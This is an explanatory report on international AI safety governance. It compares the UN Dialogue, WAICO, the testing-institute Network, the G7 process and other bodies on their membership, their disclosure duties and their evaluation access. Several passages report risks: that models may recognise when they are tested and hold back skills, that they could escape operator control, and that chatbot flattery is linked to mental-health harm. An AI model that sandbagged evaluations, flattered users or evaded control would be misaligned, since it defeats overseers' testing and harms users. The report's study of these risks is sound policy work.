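# Inclusion and enforceable transparency in international AI safety cooperation

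## Who belongs to which body, and what each can require

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' joint effort to manage the dangers of advanced AI, such as models that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or that could escape their operators' control. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies and laboratories that train them. Since 2023 governments have held four large summits on the subject, linked their testing institutes in a network, opened a forum at the United Nations and founded an organisation in Shanghai.

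How much any of these bodies can achieve depends on its breadth (how many states belong, and how much of the world's frontier AI they account for) and its depth (how much more members must do than they would have done anyway). So far, none has both. All 193 UN member states have a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot require anything of anyone. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act, but the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models, are not members. The bodies in between that might one day require more than discussion each lack either breadth or depth.

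### Where the computing power is

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, so computing power is a common proxy for a country's weight in AI. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Diplomats now tend to cite these figures.

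These numbers are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 75% and 15%, and its dataset is probably the source of the panel's figures. Pilz and colleagues built the dataset from company announcements and other public records, and they estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. The "top 500" are therefore the largest publicly documented machines. Coverage is also uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. China's share rises to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then drops, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the change was real or a result of thin data. They do trust the overall split between countries, which they checked against other sources.

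Even a perfect count of this kind would show only where the machines are located. A cluster in Texas may belong to a foreign firm, and a laboratory on another continent can rent time on it through the cloud. The count is also based on the chips' theoretical peak performance, regardless of how their owners use them. It dates from March 2025, which is a long time ago in a field where the performance of the leading machine had been doubling every nine months.

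By the UN panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. China's share is about a third, more than double its share of the computing power. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures don't settle how much a body loses when China stays out. Private companies produced 91% of all notable models, so a government that signs an agreement about frontier AI is mostly making promises about what companies will do, and must then get them to comply.

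### One model release, step by step

A hypothetical company has just trained a model and plans to release it in two months. In the company's own tests, the model could find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The company has trained it to refuse requests to do this, and it refuses most of the time.

Without rules, outsiders learn about this only if the company decides to tell them. Much of the world is close to that position now. The UN panel acknowledges that some laws require disclosure, but finds that government experts mainly receive whatever test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

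A **disclosure duty** is a binding duty to report stated facts about a model, its risks or an incident. Here it would oblige the company to report the water-plant results before release, and afterwards to report any case in which a user got past the refusals. A lot turns on who receives the report:

- *The public* might get a page stating that the model has dangerous hacking skills and outlining the safeguards. Researchers and journalists can then criticise the company's decision. But the page has to leave out the flaws themselves, or it becomes a manual.
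- *A regulator* can receive everything in confidence, including the flaws and how often the refusals fail. If it has the legal power, it can order a delay.
- *Other states* may run the same software in their own water plants. The public page is too vague to help them and the regulator's file is closed to them, so they learn what they need only if someone has a duty to tell them. For the company's home government this is an uncomfortable duty to accept, because it could mean handing a rival a working method of attack.

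Even an honest report contains only what the company thought to look for. **Evaluation access** gives an outside body permission and the technical means to test the model. That body might be an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Given three weeks with this model, the institute might discover that the model can also attack railway signals, which nobody at the company had tried. What the institute can find depends on how much access it has. The interface that paying customers use provides the model with its refusals on, but the institute can measure what the model is capable of if the refusals are turned off. Some newer methods read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and the UN panel points out that outsiders can use these on closed models only if developers give them deeper access. The panel also warns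 that models may recognize when they are being tested and could then hold back on the skills the testers are trying to measure.

**Verification** means independently checking that what a company or a state has declared is true. Testing the model is part of this, but it does not show whether the version on sale is the one the institute tested, whether the company trained it on the machines it listed, or whether the company has a stronger, undisclosed model. Someone has to inspect records, data centres or chips to find out, and in an international agreement the findings have to convince foreign governments as well as the company's own.

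Suppose the institute learns that the company knew about the railway signals and left them out of its report. **Enforcement** is whatever consequence follows. A regulator with the right powers can fine the company or block the release, while an institute without those powers can write a critical report. Between states, the consequences fall on the government, such as loss of trade or of membership rights. International bodies seldom have direct power over a private firm. A company can therefore face a heavy fine at home for hiding a risk even if its government has no obligation to anyone abroad. A government can also face consequences from its treaty partners over a company that it never punished.

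Governments can adopt any of these elements without the others. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 US executive order that sets up a framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It does not directly mention testing, and so far there is no stated plan to evaluate the models.

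### Declarations, codes and treaties

Governments use declarations to state shared aims, and a government that ignores them breaks no law. A voluntary code goes into more detail about conduct and often addresses companies directly. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. FE News, a British education news site, reported that the signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and that leading developers would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. A company that fails to publish breaks its commitment and may harm its reputation, but the code has no penalties. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it.

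Whether an agreement is binding is separate from how much it demands. A treaty may oblige its members to do little more than pay dues and attend meetings, while a voluntary code may call for detailed safety reports. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai, is an example of this difference. States ratify its founding agreement, and China had become the first to do so by November 2026, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026). But the work that the Chinese foreign ministry announced for WAICO is practical cooperation and capacity-building, above all for developing countries.

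Most of what governments have agreed about AI is not legally binding. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) argues that companies and civil society take part in AI diplomacy, but that states keep control of decisions and negotiate commitments that are soft law, meaning texts without legal obligation. Natorski describes the EU AI Act as the first international regulation of AI with legal force. In 2026, however, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

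### What the United States and China signed

The AI summits are a useful record here, because each produced a text and the list of names is public.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both countries among the 28 that, along with the European Union, took part in the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They only encouraged developers and others to provide "context-appropriate" transparency, and left them to judge what that meant.

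The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 produced two government texts, and China joined neither. Leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). In an annex they listed possible steps, including sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and stated an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that governments have a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would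 become severe without safeguards. Neither text gave any institute a right to test anything, but the wording on evaluation is more specific than in the Bletchley text.

The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the joint statement and the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Their objections, reported by Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

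Both countries returned for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Other counts range from 88 endorsers in total in Fortune (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, presumably because some governments signed late. The declaration is the broadest of the summit texts and commits participants to very little. They "take note" of a series of voluntary platforms and, under secure and trusted AI, recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration omits Seoul's language on external evaluations and risk thresholds.

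Of these five texts, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and the most specific language on testing is in a statement that China did not sign. It would be rash to infer a general rule from this, because there are only five texts, two of them come from the same summit, and the American administration changed between Seoul and Paris.

### The main bodies compared

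The table below covers the summits, the UN bodies and several smaller arrangements. The Network is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 and have since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process centres on a code of conduct for developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The US-China AI dialogue is a set of talks that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026. "None" under disclosure duty means there is no binding duty to report on models, and "none" under evaluation access means outsiders gain no right to test them.

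| Body | Members | United States | China | Legal force | Disclosure duty | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Yes | Yes | None; a forum for discussion | None | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | American experts | Chinese experts | None; scientific advice | None | None |
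| AI summits (New Delhi text) | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Declaration | None | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | No | Yes | Treaty, open for ratification | None among its announced aims | None among its announced aims |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Yes | No | None; technical cooperation | None | None; each institute makes its own arrangements with developers |
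| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Seven countries and the EU | Yes | No | Voluntary code | None; developers may publish reports | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states, the EU and others that join | Signed in 2024 | No | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | General transparency duties; none to report on particular frontier models | None |
| European Union (AI Act) | 27 countries | No, but its developers must comply to sell in the EU | No, but its developers must comply to sell in the EU | Binding law, with fines | Yes, mostly to regulators and partly to the public | Yes; the European Commission can demand it |
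| US-China AI dialogue | Two countries | Yes | Yes | Talks | None announced | None announced |

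## The case for admitting every state

The UN Secretary-General, the Chinese government and many states without a leading AI company want the bodies that govern AI to be open to every country. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that a few countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape everyone's future, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

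One argument for admitting every state is that AI could harm any of them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that AI's risks cross borders along with data and models, so no country can escape them or contain them by regulating at home. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed international body. If the only rules are those of a club of AI producers, no one has to warn the countries outside it about a model like the hypothetical one that could attack water-treatment plants.

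A related argument for admitting every state is legitimacy. People who have to live with a danger have a claim to help write the rules about it, and the governments with the most say over frontier models are also the ones whose companies gain most from lenient rules. This is a good argument for hearing every state, but a weaker one for thinking a seat is useful, because a government can attend every session and never see a test result. The seats also go to governments, and some of them represent the people at risk poorly.

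Supporters warn that states left out of a club will not simply follow its rules, and may build a body of their own. Many governments also want more AI and help using it. The UN's new forum and China's new organisation both respond to these demands, in rather different ways.

### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a single resolution, following a commitment in its 2024 Global Digital Compact. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments then discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society in the Dialogue.

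Tanner and colleagues describe the first session, which the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegates held plenaries on AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries in access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and human oversight. At the opening, Guterres called for a global system of governance and guaranteed access for developing countries. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Both of the states that matter most for frontier AI therefore attended, as they do in few other bodies, but the US representative could not commit Washington to much.

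The panel's members come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Their first annual report, which they presented at the session, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. It documents links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel sees a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

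The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because, as Tanner and colleagues report, they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. Leaving them out lets American and Chinese experts sign the same account of the risks without committing anyone to a remedy, which has some value given how little else the two countries agree on. But it also means that nobody in the UN process has the job of drafting a proposal to make safety depend less on developers' goodwill. The Dialogue could take on that job, but its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years.

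Six months of consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants a universal body mainly for safety, because governments have the votes. A ministry that puts training first may still want warnings about dangerous models, and the submissions came only from those who chose to write, so they are not a representative poll. Still, they suggest that a body which admits every state will spend much of its time on access. Supporters of open membership would reply that it should. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting on the summer's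 summits, where more than one participant saw Geneva as the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) to influence global AI governance. Others there found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

### WAICO: a founding agreement without a public text

China made its version of the argument before the UN forum existed. In 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration of principles with no organisation behind it. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, identify openness, equality, respect for sovereignty, mutual benefit and development as the organising ideas of the Initiative and of a later action plan. China's texts also address safety, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh credit them with guidelines on the risk of losing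 control of AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, together with the thirteen-point action plan. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI "an international public good". According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the official reason for founding WAICO was to answer the Global South's call to bridge the divide in digital and AI capacity. *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi similarly told Guterres that WAICO would help these countries keep pace and "avert a new intelligence divide".

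For a year no country publicly joined. Then, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The conference that opened in Shanghai on 17 July drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those represented had not signed.

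Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. They brought the total to 37. The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, when the standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification. A ministry spokesman, whom 曹 and 孙 quote, presented the decision as proof of China's commitment to the preparations and promised to keep working to launch WAICO, which was still being set up four months after the ceremony.

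It is hard to tell what these states have agreed to do, because the full text of the agreement does not appear to be publicly available in English, Chinese or Russian. We therefore don't know whether it contains any duty to disclose risks, open models to testing or report incidents. We also don't know what organs WAICO will have, how its members will vote, or how many must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

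The official summaries contain no such duty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation, governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for everyone's benefit. The RCC brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, six of which signed in July. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives slightly more detail, naming three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Promoting safe and trustworthy AI is among the objectives, but none of the three functions involves checking whether a model is safe.

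The RCC welcomed WAICO as a step towards rules that also suit countries still building their digital capacity. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. What such countries will receive is still vague. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports one concrete offer, which is that Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years. The pledge comes from China, not WAICO, and amounts to about a thousand places a year for the developing world.

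### How WAICO compares on paper

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to work out where WAICO fits among existing arrangements. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They selected fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and used a public document for each to code how it admits members, how much institutional structure it has and what it prioritises.

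For priorities, they gave each document 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and then combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, and a body earns one point for each of five things it has in place: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own money, rules for taking votes and a settled list of members. These are some of their scores:

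| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| The Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing multilateral body combines membership open to any sovereign state, no values test for admission and an agenda centred on development. Only China's own Initiative shares all three features. In their account, the Western-led bodies accept a smaller membership for the sake of cohesion, while WAICO accepts "normative thinness as the price of breadth".

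How many instruments fall in the corner depends a lot on the index. The index adds three terms and subtracts only two, so a document that fully stressed all five principles would score +1, which is also the score of UNESCO's recommendation. That recommendation is open to all and scores only half a point below the Chinese Initiative, so a slightly looser boundary would put a third instrument in the corner.

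A second difficulty matters more for combining inclusion with enforceable duties. The index subtracts safety from development, so a body that took both very seriously would score near the middle, close to one that cared about neither. The index can show which way a body leans, but it can't help identify one that promotes both development and safety.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether other coders would give the same scores, and that they chose the two axes from theory instead of deriving them from the data. They also note that their fifteen cases are a small part of a field in which an earlier inventory found more than a hundred bodies. Readers might object that the study omits the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that already works on closing the digital divide. The researchers answer that it is a technical agency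 that would fall near the centre of their map, though they did not code it.

The biggest limit is that they were coding a plan. They read WAICO's priorities from a founding statement, and founding statements tend to be broad and generous, while several of the comparators are legal texts that governments had haggled over line by line. To their credit, they wrote down three expectations that later events could contradict:

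- *Members would mostly be developing countries with little presence in the Western-led bodies.* This looks right so far. None of the signatories named in the reports of the signings belongs to the G7.
- *WAICO would set no political or values-based condition for joining.* The spread of signatories fits, but nobody can confirm it without the text.
- *Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI*, a values-based group launched in 2020. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, so there is some overlap.

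### Do excluded states build rival bodies?

WAICO is the obvious example for the claim that excluding states leads them to create rival institutions. Guey and colleagues read it as a case of "competitive regime creation", a term the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane use when dissatisfied states set up new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. The Global Partnership defined itself by shared democratic values. The Network left China out in November 2024, and China proposed WAICO eight months later.

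The timing suggests that exclusion played a part, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2023, a year before the Network existed, China issued its Initiative and took part in the Bletchley summit. It also founded WAICO despite having a full seat in the UN Dialogue. A government that wants to write rules may prefer a body it hosts, even if many other bodies admit it.

The gap that WAICO addresses existed regardless. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in the coding puts development at the centre of its agenda, and six score zero on it. A state that wanted help with AI could have found these bodies irrelevant even if it had been invited.

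The smaller members don't have to choose a side either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. For such a government, the two bodies are more like two places to ask for help than rival camps. Guey and colleagues themselves think the evidence best fits a modest reading of WAICO as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries work out a common position to take into larger forums.

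### Members first, duties later

The most serious objection to WAICO is that it offers few clear commitments. Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formalisation, the joint lowest score of the fifteen. They also relay sceptics' questions about who will pay, who will decide and how WAICO can admit every state and still have effective rules. WAICO has since gained a signed agreement and a list of founding members, but those questions still have no public answer.

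Defenders can reply that membership has to come before duties. States are more likely to accept rules they helped to write, and many today lack an institute that could carry out a duty to test or report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh come close to this position. They put safety first among the aims of a global framework, but call inclusiveness the "prerequisite" for countries to consult and build it together.

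They also list the lack of clear accountability and effective supervision among the main failings of current AI governance, and they look for remedies in other fields. One of their models is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical assistance. That example only partly supports the reply, because it shows that one institution can provide both help and scrutiny, but WAICO has so far announced only the help.

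Their report, completed in November 2025 and posted as a preprint a year later, also proposes duties that differ by country and assessments of compliance tied to reputation. It makes little sense to ask the same of Togo as of a country that trains frontier models, and differing duties would avoid this. Damage to reputation is a gentler sanction than a fine or a loss of trade, so a reluctant government would accept it more easily. It would work only if the assessors could find out what a developer had left out of its report and the government concerned minded the embarrassment.

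Such a scheme would also put the heaviest duties on the United States and China, the two hardest states to bind. WAICO could try it without waiting for the United States. Among its known members, China has by far the most frontier developers, so a duty to disclose risks to fellow members would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and the other members would receive warnings while bearing little of the burden. Whether WAICO adopts such a duty depends largely on what China is willing to offer the other members.

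## The case for starting with a small group and admitting others on conditions

Supporters of a club, a body that admits only states meeting some condition, would reverse the order WAICO follows. A few states would first accept demanding duties among themselves, and others could join later by accepting the same ones.

The first argument for starting with a small group is that some test results and methods need to stay secret. A government whose institute has tested the hypothetical water-plant model is unlikely to send the details to 193 states, but it might send them to four or five with which it already exchanges intelligence. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest sharing methods for evaluating national security risks only among institutes that have such ties and secure systems. They add that techniques for bringing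 out a model's full abilities during a test could also help a rival build a stronger model.

A small group can also move faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groupings for writing safety standards and rates each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly wealthy allies of the United States, rate high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide committee gets the opposite ratings. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, but the gap in speed is plausible, since the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically revises a standard every five years and most frontier models are surpassed within one.

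Starting with a small group also lets the founders write the terms while few parties have to agree. States that come later can accept those terms or stay out, so they are less able to weaken them. This assumes that the founders will refuse to make exceptions for powerful latecomers.

### Shared values or accepted duties

Some supporters of clubs would make shared values the condition for joining, usually democracy and respect for human rights. Others would require applicants to accept duties, such as reporting dangerous test results and letting outsiders test models, whatever their political system.

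A club based on duties and a club based on values would make different decisions in the most important cases. If China agreed to outside testing, the duties club would have to admit it, while the values club would still refuse. If the United States rejected outside testing, the values club would keep its most important member and go without the tests, while the duties club would have to turn away the country with most of the world's known AI computing power.

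For anyone who wants both breadth and depth, duties seem a better condition for membership than values, because a government can change its testing policy much faster than its political system. Defenders of the values condition can reply that members can never check everything, so they rely partly on a country's courts, journalists and whistleblowers to expose a company or ministry that lies. A promise to disclose is therefore less credible where the state controls all of these.

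Some existing clubs appear to require neither democracy nor openness to model testing. Ten governments signed a declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco in November 2026, under the American-led Pax Silica initiative. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, among the signatories. The declaration contains no announced duty to open models to testing. The condition for joining seems closer to alignment with Washington. Pax Silica has grown quickly on those terms, with 24 members by June according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

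### The Network

The Network of testing institutes is the nearest thing to a small technical club for AI safety. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed four priorities:

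- *Research* on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results.
- *Testing*, where members would work towards common best practices and might run joint exercises, as they later did.
- *Guidance*, such as shared ways of interpreting test results.
- *Inclusion* of countries at all levels of development, through accessible information and technical tools.

The phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" accompanies all four. Each institute therefore decides for itself what to share.

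The mission statement sets no political test for membership, and Adan and colleagues noted just before the launch that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. So no published rule excluded China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports three explanations that observers gave privately for China's absence. China may have been slow to create an institute because of bureaucratic friction or a lack of precedent. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco meetings.

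In February 2025, China presented a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and says it represents China in dealings with foreign institutes. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms that the Network still had the same ten members seventeen months later. The lack of a Chinese institute might explain China's absence from the Network in November 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for its continued absence.

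American policy is a more likely obstacle to China's entry. The network's US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the aim of American participation as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with that aim seems unlikely to sponsor China's entry.

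At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus on the science of measurement reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two months later the members published eight points of consensus, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should have clear objectives and report their methods so that others can repeat the work. What information evaluators should share or withhold remained an open question. The first full guidance document, written mainly for independent evaluators, followed in July 2026. In a companion piece, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency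 as possible, except for details that would help people misuse a model, such as test data on biological or chemical weapons.

This work is useful, and common methods would make it easier for one institute to trust another's results. If the small-group argument is right, ten members, most of them allies, should also be able to agree that an institute that finds a severe danger must warn the others, but the Network has announced no such duty.

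Adan and colleagues recommended against trying to arrange access to unreleased models through the Network, because the information could be too sensitive even for some core members. Companies might also refuse voluntary testing if they knew the results would be shared across the Network. The American and British institutes probably get access partly because developers operate in their countries and feel some pressure to cooperate. The Network can't apply that pressure. If deep sharing depends on trust, ten members may already be too many, at least for the most sensitive findings.

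### The G7 questionnaire and the Council of Europe treaty

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process focuses more on companies than on states. Its 2023 code of conduct lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the G7 later added a reporting framework. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) describes the framework as an extensive voluntary questionnaire covering safety and security incidents, how an organisation finds, evaluates and reduces risks, and its commitments on corporate responsibility. By the June 2025 summit, 20 organisations had submitted transparency reports, according to *PAI's recommendations for the G7 2025 Summit* (Partnership on AI, 2025).

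Nobody evaluates the answers. Da Mota and colleagues point out that an organisation that completes the form but reports false facts or poor practices still receives recognition under the process's brand, although the website says this is not an endorsement. They would like governments to make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and they propose a council of governments, companies and others to review the submissions. They concede that even with these changes the framework would not bind states.

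The questionnaire could still be useful to a club based on duties. Every developer gets the same questions, and a company in Shenzhen could answer them as easily as one in San Francisco. A government that wanted to join could start by requiring its companies to report. Existing members would have to impose the same requirement first, and they would need a way to catch false answers.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is legally binding, unlike the G7 framework. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. States that ratify it must report periodically to a conference of the parties on how they apply it, but it provides for no fines or trade measures against a party that fails to comply.

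The treaty exempts much of what a frontier safety agreement would need to cover. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So it would do little about the water-plant model in the two months before its release. States can either apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

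A state outside the Council that took no part in drafting the convention can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. China took no part, so any single party could keep it out.

### What the AI companies asked for in Évian

In June 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies took their own proposals for a club to the G7, joining its leaders for a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June. The timing was awkward, because five days earlier the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, and that Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer.

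News reports often ran the proposals together, but they differ in what they would create and whom they would leave out:

- *Sam Altman of OpenAI* wanted an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Two weeks later Altman went further in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum under American leadership that would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and "follow the rules".
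- *Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind* asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. By September OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a version of this idea, a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, as AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.
- *Dario Amodei of Anthropic* urged democracies not to splinter. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays an account from someone with knowledge of the talks, in which Amodei called for structured access to frontier models and for trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. Amodei also wanted countries to cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

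Altman's later proposal is the closest to a club based on duties, and it rewards joining. He also named as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included the Soviet Union from the start. But after the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries". Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) also reports him saying that the United States would lead the forum and that standards could help secure continued access to frontier models. This was a real inducement for allies who had just lost that access overnight, though it also reminded them who controlled it.

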